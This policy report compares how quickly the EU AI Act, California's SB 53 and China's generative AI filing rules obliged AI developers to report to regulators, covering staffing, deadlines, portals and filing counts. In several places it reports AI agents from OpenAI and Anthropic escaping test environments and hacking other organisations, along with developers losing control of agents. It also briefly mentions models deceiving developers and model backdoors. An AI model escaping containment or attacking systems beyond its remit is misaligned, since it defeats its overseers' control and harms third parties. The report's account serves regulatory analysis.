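Recruitment was already a problem when the duties began. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written a few weeks later, contrasted the office with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and was free of much government bureaucracy. At least two members of the AI Office had moved to the institute that year.

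Most of the office's staff do work other than overseeing general-purpose models, such as promoting AI research and innovation, so figures for its size are easy to misread. The two units that matter most for this oversight are the one that handles regulation and compliance and the one that examines the safety of the most advanced models.

| Group | People or posts |
|---|---|
| Whole AI Office, July 2026 | 145 |
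| Regulation and compliance unit, July 2026 | 34 |
| AI safety unit, July 2026 | 38 |
| Extra posts proposed for 2027 | 38 |
| Recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | At least 160 |

The first four figures come from Soares, who got the staff numbers from a Commission official. Other counts differ slightly. The Next Web put the safety unit at 36 people, while Virkkunen told the European Parliament it had more than 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She also said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two units together had roughly 70 people when enforcement began, about half the office.

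The office had to start enforcing the law without 38 additional staff, whose posts should count as planned. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, gave the impression that they had just arrived, reporting on 31 July 2026 that the EU was "now expanding" the office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares had reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* similarly said that the Commission had advertised new contract positions and expected about 40 to become available during 2027.

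In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier plan to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement. The Commission's earlier published staff total was "more than 125", compared with 145 in July 2026. This suggests that the office had not filled most of those 53 posts when its powers began, though some of the 38 may be the same posts under a newer plan.

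The recommendation of at least 160 staff comes from a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites. It covers only staff who supervise general-purpose models, so it should be compared with the 72 people in the two units rather than the office's total of 145. Adding all 38 proposed posts would bring the units to 110, which is 50 short of the recommended minimum. Even 110 overstates the staff available for this work, because the compliance unit also handles other parts of the Act. The 160 is a judgement about what good supervision needs, and a well-chosen team of 110 might do better than a weak one of 160. But reaching 160 by 2030 would require hiring well beyond the current proposal.

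The scientific panel's 60 outside experts can fill some of the gap, though they advise the office and don't work there full time. Christoph also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who estimated that about 35 people were working on enforcement, told Soares that they should concentrate on the few providers building the most capable models.

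### The first requests and the expected investigations

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after getting them and 802 days after the AI Act was signed. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen didn't tell Euractiv which companies received either set of questions.

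According to Euractiv, a company can't be fined for failing to respond to these requests, but the Commission can send a second request, and a company that doesn't answer that one risks a fine. A false, incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine. Cornelißen puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models.

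On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The law did allow those measures, but the only formal step the Commission had made public was to request information.

The next requests concerned the summer's security breaches, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. On 14 October, 73 days after the powers began, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests to the two companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the office had already examined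 documents the companies had volunteered and found them insufficient.

That finding helps to date the fourth mark, the first usable report that officials finished assessing. Assessment under the Act could begin on day 415, when the duties started. Euronews' report on day 853 is the first clear public sign that staff had examined safety documents and acted on what was missing. The true date is probably earlier than day 853, since staff had discussed risk management with companies throughout the grace year. But those discussions were confidential and the summer's documents were voluntary, so the public evidence doesn't allow a narrower range.

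Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the investigations could open in December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, 126 days after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

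Opening an investigation would start the process that can end in a fine, but the Commission can act to protect the public before it opens one. Its rules of procedure allow it to demand information, evaluate a model or request changes first. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep it off the market temporarily, based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law.

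A fine could still be years away. Lawyers dispute whether the Act's exemption for research covers the breaches. The companies could also object that the breaches came to light in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The rules set no deadline for finishing a case, but the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

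The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. Its main duties began in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million on 20 July 2026, according to Patašiūtė and colleagues, almost three years after the duties began. If the AI Office took that long after gaining its powers, it would issue a comparable fine in mid-2029, about five years after the AI Act's signature. A settlement could come much sooner, because a provider can offer to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission can make that promise legally binding without imposing a fine.

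## California: a reporting duty three months after signature

SB 53's reporting duties took effect 94 days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, compared with 415 days in the EU. It is unclear whether anyone has sent the state a report it could use.

| Date | What happens | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Signature | 0 |
| 1 January 2026 | Duties and penalties apply | 94 |
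| 10 August 2026 at the latest | Reporting portal open | 315 or fewer |
| 27 October 2026 | Assembly hearing reviews the law's results | 393 |
| From 1 January 2027 | First yearly summary of incidents due | 459 |

The portal's opening is the hardest step to put a date on, because the Cal OES page that links to the portal doesn't say when it opened. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a hearing on 10 August, records an official saying that the state had launched the portal since the law passed. In March the governor was still asking for money to "establish a mechanism" for reports in the budget year starting on 1 July, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The portal may not have existed yet, or Cal OES may have needed the money for one it had already opened.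 Developers may have had a portal from the day the reporting duty began, or may have gone up to 221 days without one.

### What developers have to send

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. A company that takes three months to discover an incident still has 15 days after that to report it. A developer may amend its report if it learns more later, but it doesn't have to. The law also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

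If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES, the office that collects AI reports. It makes sense to alert the people who can respond to an emergency, but even for the most dangerous incidents, a company could call the police on the first day and send Cal OES its report two weeks later.

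Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of internal-use risks every three months, unless they tell it in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. A company that kept the default and began counting on 1 January 2026 would have owed its first summary around the start of April and its second around the start of July. These summaries could be more valuable than incident reports because officials can learn about a model's risks before anything goes wrong. But Cal OES receives only a summary of each assessment, and the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be.

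The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a serious danger or a violation of the law. This could help officials learn of incidents that a company has failed to report. It will help less where companies rely on contractors, because legislators removed contractors from the protection shortly before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

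### Who can read the reports

The public can't request any of these reports, but Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

The clause that permits this sharing doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. If a developer warned in a summary that an internal model could help someone make a biological weapon, the people best able to judge that warning would probably work for the federal government, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no express authority to show them the summary.

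From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report, with anonymised and aggregated information, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Anonymising and aggregating the information will be difficult because so few companies train frontier models that even a short description of a single incident could reveal the developer. The report doesn't have to cover the quarterly summaries, so the public may never learn how many Cal OES receives.

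Legislators will know little more than the public unless Cal OES or the Attorney General chooses to send them individual reports. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained that legislators were learning about incidents only afterwards, too late to prepare for them with laws or money.

Cal OES could also lose some of its incident reports to the federal government. It can accept a federal rule as a substitute if the rule is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, even if the rule doesn't require any report to California. This is only a future possibility. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the federal government had yet to provide a national framework for catastrophic AI risk.

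### How the state moved so quickly

California gave the work to an existing agency. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), a part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's response to cyber threats, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Snow said the centre had been operating since 2018 and worked directly with the FBI and with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It had experience handling sensitive information from companies, although judging whether a model is deceiving its developer takes different expertise from dealing with a hacked network.

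The statute also sets the deadlines and lists what the incident form must contain, so Cal OES could build the form without first writing regulations.

The final amendments left the state with less to set up. An earlier draft would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the rulemaking power and the audits while narrowing the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

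California saved time at the start, but it only postponed some of the work. AI developers are finding ways to get more from a given amount of computing, so the state will probably need to revise its computing threshold. The Attorney General could have done that by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature must pass another bill to adopt them, which will be slower.

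The final version of the bill was also new when the state had to implement it. The amended text the Assembly committee analysed is dated 5 September 2025, 24 days before Newsom signed it and 118 days before the duties began.

### The year before the signature

The 94 days also leave out the previous year, when California could have had an AI safety law if Newsom had not vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. That bill was broader than SB 53 and came from the same senator, Scott Wiener. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

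Legislators spent much less than a year on the reporting rules. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. On 9 July, 82 days before the signature, his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that turned it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The Legislature moved quickly once the governor's experts had settled on an approach he was willing to support.

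California took 459 days from the veto to make developers report, slightly longer than the EU took from signature. The comparison is unfair to California because it leaves out the years the EU spent on the AI Act before signing it, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021.

The year lost to the veto matters more because officials missed a year of practice. If Newsom had signed a reporting law in September 2024 and it had taken effect equally fast, Cal OES or another agency would have had 18 months to prepare, instead of six, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But SB 1047 was more demanding and might have taken longer to set up. The state would also have had to implement it without the experts' report.

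The value of those extra months depends on what the law would have covered. A year of practice with SB 53's narrow definition of an incident might have taught officials very little. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports for Mission Local that Wiener considers it a mistake that the narrower law didn't cover the OpenAI attack. Newsom has also criticized SB 53, saying it "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. The veto may therefore have done more to narrow California's law than to delay it.

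### Two posts to receive the reports

In his proposed budget for 2026–27, Newsom asked for two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the two reporting mechanisms. He also asked for eight posts for the Attorney General's Department of Justice, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. In March, Senate budget committee staff recommended leaving both requests open, so these figures are what the governor requested and don't show how many people the state hired.

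Two posts is very few for this work. The same budget proposed three at Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets during evacuations, and Cal OES would have 1,914 positions in total. The EU's two main oversight units have roughly 70 people, though they also have more to do. If several companies each sent a summary every three months, two people would struggle even to read them closely.

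The larger request for the Department of Justice suggests that the administration expected enforcement to take more work than reading reports. Another possible explanation is that the state planned its staffing for an earlier version of the bill, in which the Attorney General received the reports. The Senate's budget staff found the department's request roughly in line with estimates made while legislators were considering the bill, and those estimates left out Cal OES because of the late amendments.

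Even if legislators approved the full request, the new funds would not have arrived until California's budget year started on 1 July, 181 days after the duties began. Until then, Cal OES would have had to rely on its existing staff or find money elsewhere. Cal-CSIC staff also had other new AI work, including a playbook for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity. On the day of the August hearing, Newsom announced an AI cyber defence programme at the same centre.

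Cal OES has recruited at least one person who knows the subject well, Michael Chen, who contributed to the study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. One specialist could make a large difference to such a small team, but the team would be badly short of expertise if that person took a job at an AI company, as two other contributors to the study have done.

### What the August hearing found

The Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity held a joint hearing on 10 August 2026, 221 days after the reporting duties began. The hearing was mainly about AI and hacking, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, also asked whether SB 53 was working. She said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

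Her main reason was that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, which would leave developers with nothing to comply with if it were still true. But the law can apply before any model is finished, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold. Snow also said that after the summer's incidents, Cal-CSIC had briefed frontier AI developers on their reporting obligations, which suggests it thought the law already applied to them.

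Bauer-Kahan then asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through the portal. He said the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and sharing information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. He didn't say whether any reports had arrived.

Snow seems to have meant that the Hugging Face attack wasn't serious enough to count as a critical safety incident. He had already told the hearing that the public knew about the summer's incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily. But his answer doesn't explain what happened to the quarterly summaries, which large developers must submit even if they have no incidents. On the default schedule, two should have been due from each company by then. Perhaps they had arrived and Snow preferred not to discuss confidential documents, although giving a total would have revealed very little. Or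 the companies may have chosen slower schedules, or failed to send anything.

Snow's confidence about the attack is also surprising, because OpenAI's own witness, John Lindsay, told the same hearing that the company was still investigating and couldn't yet classify the incident legally. Arnold and Llerena had also found the law hard to apply to the case. Cal OES may have had good reasons for reaching a firm view sooner, but Snow didn't give them.

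The incident-reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but the committee's background paper said that it applied only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Bauer-Kahan also listed a spending threshold among the conditions that would have required OpenAI to report. A smaller developer that relied on either account could wrongly conclude that it had no duty to report.

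By August the state had a portal and legal powers to penalise large developers, but Cal OES was still working out how to respond to a serious report. Snow said Cal-CSIC was "establishing standard operating procedures" so that the state would have clear options and could bring in the right agencies. Those procedures should have been ready when the duties began, since a developer could have reported an emergency on the first day.

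When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the thresholds gave the state enough information, Snow said Cal OES was still evaluating them and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change. Bauer-Kahan replied that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53. Some of that information was valuable. Snow knew, for example, that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack. But companies can stop these disclosures at any time, and those most willing to share may not be the ones with the most serious problems.

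### From oversight hearing to new bills

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held a separate "outcomes review" of SB 53 on 27 October, 393 days after signature. Legislators questioned experts and company executives about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents. They promised to introduce a comprehensive package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Bauer-Kahan said it wasn't acceptable to release these models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences".

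The two hearings didn't settle whether the law had produced any mandatory incident reports. In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) said it was still unclear whether any incident in the past year had met the threshold, and that much of what people knew about the recent losses of control came from voluntary reporting. The first yearly summary should help, but it will have no incident reports to summarise if developers have filed none.

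Newsom separately issued an executive order in September directing state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. The state published them on 18 November, 415 days after he signed SB 53. An executive order can coordinate agencies without legislation, but it can't change the thresholds or penalties in a statute. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so what happens to the recommendations will depend largely on his successor and the Legislature. Anthropic wrote to him in October suggesting a stronger measure that would let courts block AI programs that pose severe risks.

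Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the bill to toughen SB 53, would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's losses of control. Developers would have to report these incidents to the government within 24 hours, and tell an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about it.

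For a case like the Hugging Face attack, the broader definition would matter more than the shorter deadline. The attack began on 9 July, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July. Even if the company had noticed the attack on the first day and had a duty to report it, SB 53 would have given it until 24 July. A 24-hour deadline could have helped officials respond while the attack was still under way, but only if OpenAI had noticed it in time.

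If AB 1 moves through the Legislature as quickly as SB 53 did, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Cal OES would then have waited 824 days after Newsom signed SB 53 for the power to demand information about incidents, compared with 780 days for the European Commission.

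## China: required filing before a service opens to the public

China's regulators gained the power to demand information about generative AI services, and to order companies to suspend them, 36 days after signing the Interim Measures. The filing duty began the same day. In practice, each company must then wait for officials to clear its service before opening it to the public.

| Date | What happens | Days since signature |
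|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Registry for recommendation algorithms begins | About 16 months before |
| 10 July 2023 | Signature | 0 |
| 15 August 2023 | Filing duty and powers begin | 36 |
| 31 December 2023 at the latest | First services cleared | 174 or fewer |
| 29 February 2024 | Technical document on what to test | 234 |
| 2 April 2024 | First national list of cleared services | 267 |
| 30 April 2024 | Shanghai's filing procedure | 295 |
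| 25 April 2025 | National standard issued | 655 |
| 1 November 2025 | National standard takes effect | 845 |

The Chinese text of the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), gives the signature and start dates. The agency posted it on its website on 13 July, which left companies 33 days to study the final version before it took effect.

The first clearance is harder to date, but it probably fell between day 36 and day 174. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* reports that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, so the other 64 must have finished in 2023. Since clearance follows a review, China had its first usable reports within six months of signature, at least on the subjects the filing covers.

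The CAC published its first national list on 2 April 2024, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2024), a monthly register of new rules. That was 231 days after the filing duty began.

### Starting before the rules were finished

Companies already had a website for filing under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules required them to file within ten working days of opening a service, so officials couldn't use the filing to hold up a launch. The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, and Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. The entry for trending searches on Weibo, a social media platform, described an algorithm that added up three kinds of popularity and multiplied the total by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed.

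According to the registry's user manual, officials received more information than the public. Companies had to name the datasets they used for training and upload an assessment of their algorithm's security, though they apparently didn't have to submit the code. Sheehan and Du doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand all of it, citing a report that staff from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors when they met its officials. But they expected the registry to help the CAC see what information it lacked and to give it a starting point for demanding more. The CAC did demand much more of generative AI a year later, when it began testing the models themselves.

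In the summer of 2023, according to Bit Wise, the authorities used a 2018 security assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police, as a stopgap. Once the Interim Measures were final, they replaced it with the stricter filing procedure. One Chinese lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

App stores could block access to services even before the new duty began. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun (解 and 赵, 2023). The store told developers they lacked the licences needed to operate in China and pointed them to existing rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated media.

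A national standards committee issued detailed technical guidance on what to test, but only 198 days after the filing duty began. According to Mok (2024), Shanghai, one of the country's main centres of AI development, published its filing procedure two months later in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. All 64 services cleared in 2023 therefore went through before either document was out. Starting without these documents got reviews under way quickly, but companies had to prepare for tests that officials were still working out.

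### One filing from start to finish

China's legal duty to file covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and officials apply that description to nearly any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Sabio's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that helps foreign companies enter China, says a company offering such a service to the public needs a full filing if it builds its own model, adjusts an open-source model, or runs someone else's open-source model on its own servers.

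The start-up applies to the CAC's office in the province where it is registered as a company. It usually also files with the older algorithm registry, a practice Chinese lawyers call "double filing".

The company has to test its own data and model before officials test anything. The current benchmark is a national standard, available in English as Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The company samples each source of training data and must reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. At least 90% of the model's sampled, unfiltered answers must be free of all 31 risks the standard lists. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all the others, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

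ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a filing that includes a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies run 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. Companies must also submit their user agreement and the rules they give to the people who label training data.

Officials then use test accounts to try the product. Sabio says applications often stall because the product doesn't match the documents, for example when a safety control they describe doesn't work in the test version. It is unclear who does most of the testing. Some people Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only passed documents to the national CAC. Lawyers also said the CAC had outsourced tests to other institutions. The practice may differ between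 provinces.

A developer that fails can change its model and try again. One that passes gets a filing number, which it must display prominently in the product or on its details page. The provincial office announces the clearance, and the CAC adds the service to its national list, which it has updated every two months in 2026.

An application that only calls an already filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration. The provincial office handles it and issues a launch number. According to Sabio, a developer can usually write its own prompts for the model and still qualify, but changing the model's weights is likely to trigger a full filing. An application built on a foreign model not filed in China generally can't use registration.

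Registration saves officials from examining the same model hundreds of times. It works best when the application barely changes what the model can do. An agent that can make payments or operate other software may be much more dangerous than the chatbot that officials originally tested, but ChinaTalk reports that agents generally get only a provincial review.

### How long developers wait

Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, in *China's AI Landscape*, provides the best evidence on waiting times. It estimates that a review usually takes two to five months for a model and two to three months for an application that uses an existing model. Registrations of new applications surged about three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and registrations of new models surged after about six months. These delays fit the estimates,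 but they also include the time companies needed to build their products.

Consultants give similar figures. ChinaTalk's writer posed as a student start-up and contacted online vendors who prepare filings, one of whom quoted 15 working days to write the documents and about four months for the review. A company whose application fails may have to start again, which could delay its launch by as much as a year. Sabio says only that a full filing can take several months and that the government guarantees no processing time. These estimates come from people selling help with the procedure, who benefit if it looks difficult but also need customers to believe their filings will be approved.

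All of these figures may understate the wait, because the government publishes only successful filings. A company that has spent a year adjusting its model without success doesn't appear in the records. According to Bit Wise, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

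The time a filing takes matters more than the money. Vendors quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a generative AI filing, which is trivial for a large company, and some local governments offer much larger rewards to companies that complete one. But a start-up with a few months of funding may run out of money before the review ends.

Companies can avoid some of the wait by selling to businesses or launching abroad first, and Bit Wise suggested that some might. If many do, a slow review will leave officials knowing less about what Chinese developers are building.

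### What the filing counts show

Completed filings have risen quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 totals. Two notices in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) cover early 2026, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the June count. The latest count is from the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

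| Up to | Services filed | New since the row above | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | – | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 |

Officials cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The government can evidently process many more filings than it could in 2024.

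The counts don't show how carefully anyone reads the filings. Reviews could have sped up because the CAC hired more people, because applicants learned what to submit, or because officials now check less. The CAC's notices don't include the number of applicants, pending filings or reviewers. If reviews still take two to five months, the September and October pace implies that roughly 130 to 330 services are under review at any time. Whether that is manageable depends on how many people review them.

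The pace also varies. GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025) gives a total of 611 by 1 November 2025, so officials cleared 137 services in the last two months of that year, but only 48 in the next two. A rush to finish before the end of the year, followed by the Lunar New Year holiday, seems a more likely explanation than a drop in reviewing capacity.

Local subsidies make the figures even harder to interpret. Qian found dozens of cities offering between ¥500,000 and ¥5 million per filing. Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from ¥2 million to ¥5 million between 2023 and 2025. Some companies may therefore file a model mainly to collect the money, and reviewers have to deal with these applications along with the important ones. Local governments also like to cite the number of filings as a sign of innovation.

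The work is also unevenly spread. Five provinces and cities account for more than 80% of the models and applications in Qian's data. Beijing had over 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Registration shifts work from the national CAC to provincial offices, but much of it goes to the few that are already busiest. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) reports that Shanghai had registered 211 applications by 3 August 2026. That was more than a quarter of the national total at the end of that month.

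Many products may never have gone through either procedure. In 2026 the CAC ran a national campaign against misuse of AI, and failure to file was one of its targets. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. By the end of June, only 1,586 services and applications had completed filing or registration. The 14,000 include products that broke other rules, so they don't measure how many companies skipped the filing. Still, the state can't rely on the filing alone to find out which products are on the market.

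### What officials learn about advanced AI

The filing is mainly a way to control what chatbots say to the public. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the focus of the official tests. ChinaTalk found that the CAC rarely stresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or the danger that a model will pursue goals its developer didn't intend. When leading Chinese companies did badly on tests of such dangers, regulators hardly reacted.

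The 90% pass mark illustrates the problem. Filters can catch some of a chatbot's occasional unacceptable political answers, and officials can ask for corrections later. But a single correct answer about how to make a biological weapon could cause a disaster. A test for that danger would have to show whether the model can give such help at all, including to a skilled user trying to get around its safeguards. The share of acceptable answers in a sample reveals very little about this.

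The Measures also exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could train a model that finds security flaws better than any human expert and use it internally for a year without filing anything under these rules. Companies have a continuing duty to report to the authorities when they discover illegal content or users breaking the law, but only for services they offer to the public. This duty would not cover an escape from a test environment like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, though other Chinese laws might still require a report of the hacking.

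Officials may also miss changes to models they have cleared. Qian found that the registry lists DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single entry, even though a new version can be far more capable than the one originally filed. In September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were on the list, the CAC recorded a change to the details of one. Developers are supposed to reassess their models after major updates, and Bit Wise reported that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, so its officials may know more than the registry shows. Still, they have no routine filing that would alert them to a large jump in ability.

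Recent changes address some of the more serious risks, but only to a limited extent. The 2025 national standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and to check their development software for security flaws. These checks could stop an attacker from secretly taking control of a widely used model, but they aren't designed to find out whether the model itself has dangerous abilities.

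In July 2026, separate rules took effect for AI services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions, and the first of these services completed filing in September or October. The CAC also began listing services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence. Both changes extend the filing system to new kinds of public product. Merits & Tree's bulletin for July noted that China's main economic planning agency wanted to speed up work on a national AI law, which could cover models that companies use only internally.

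Some testing for severe risks already happens outside the filing. ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has said it uses a service from the technology company NetEase to check for dangerous capabilities before release. The CAC could make such tests part of the filing, since it already has access to models before launch and can hold back a service that fails. The CAC would need a new standard and evaluators with quite different skills from those who check political content. To cover internal models, the regulators would also have to change the scope of the Measures or wait for the national law.

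## What makes the delay long or short

Thirty-six days after signing their rules, China's regulators could order a company to suspend a service, while the European Commission waited 780 days for comparable powers. The table compares all three regimes on the five marks, in days since enactment.

| Mark | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Application date | 415 | 94 | 36 |
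| Intake channel open | Unknown, probably 415 to 566 | Unknown, 315 at the latest | Before enactment |
| First usable report assessed | Unknown, between 415 and 853 | Unknown, no public sign of one | Unknown, probably 36 to 174 |
| Power to compel or penalise | 780 | 94 | 36 |

All the exact figures in the table are dates that lawmakers or regulators wrote into the text. The unknown cells are for steps that depend on officials' work, which governments rarely announce. The table therefore shows more about what lawmakers chose than about how fast agencies can move.

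California's duties began after 94 days, so reporting laws don't always take years to bind anyone. But three cases can't show how much time any single cause adds, because the regimes differ in too many ways. China had an older registry to build on, the power to hold back products, and companies that probably could do little to resist their regulator. Any of these could explain its speed. Other laws and projects help to separate the causes, and for some there is a fuller record of what went wrong.

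### Rules that must come before the duty

The longest delays can come from delegated rulemaking, in which a legislature writes a duty in general terms and tells an agency to decide who must report and what they must send. If nobody has to report until the agency finishes its rules, anything that slows the agency also delays the reports.

The reporting duties in the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, don't apply until the rules under it take effect. Operators of critical infrastructure will then have to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about serious hacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress gave CISA two years to propose the rules and another 18 months to finish them, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

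| Date | What happened | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | Signature | 0 |
| 15 March 2024 | Legal deadline for the proposal | 731 |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes the proposal | About 760 |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule | About 1,300 |
| May 2026 | CISA misses its second target | About 1,520 |
| September 2026 | CISA misses its third target | About 1,645 |
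| 1 October 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review | 1,661 |
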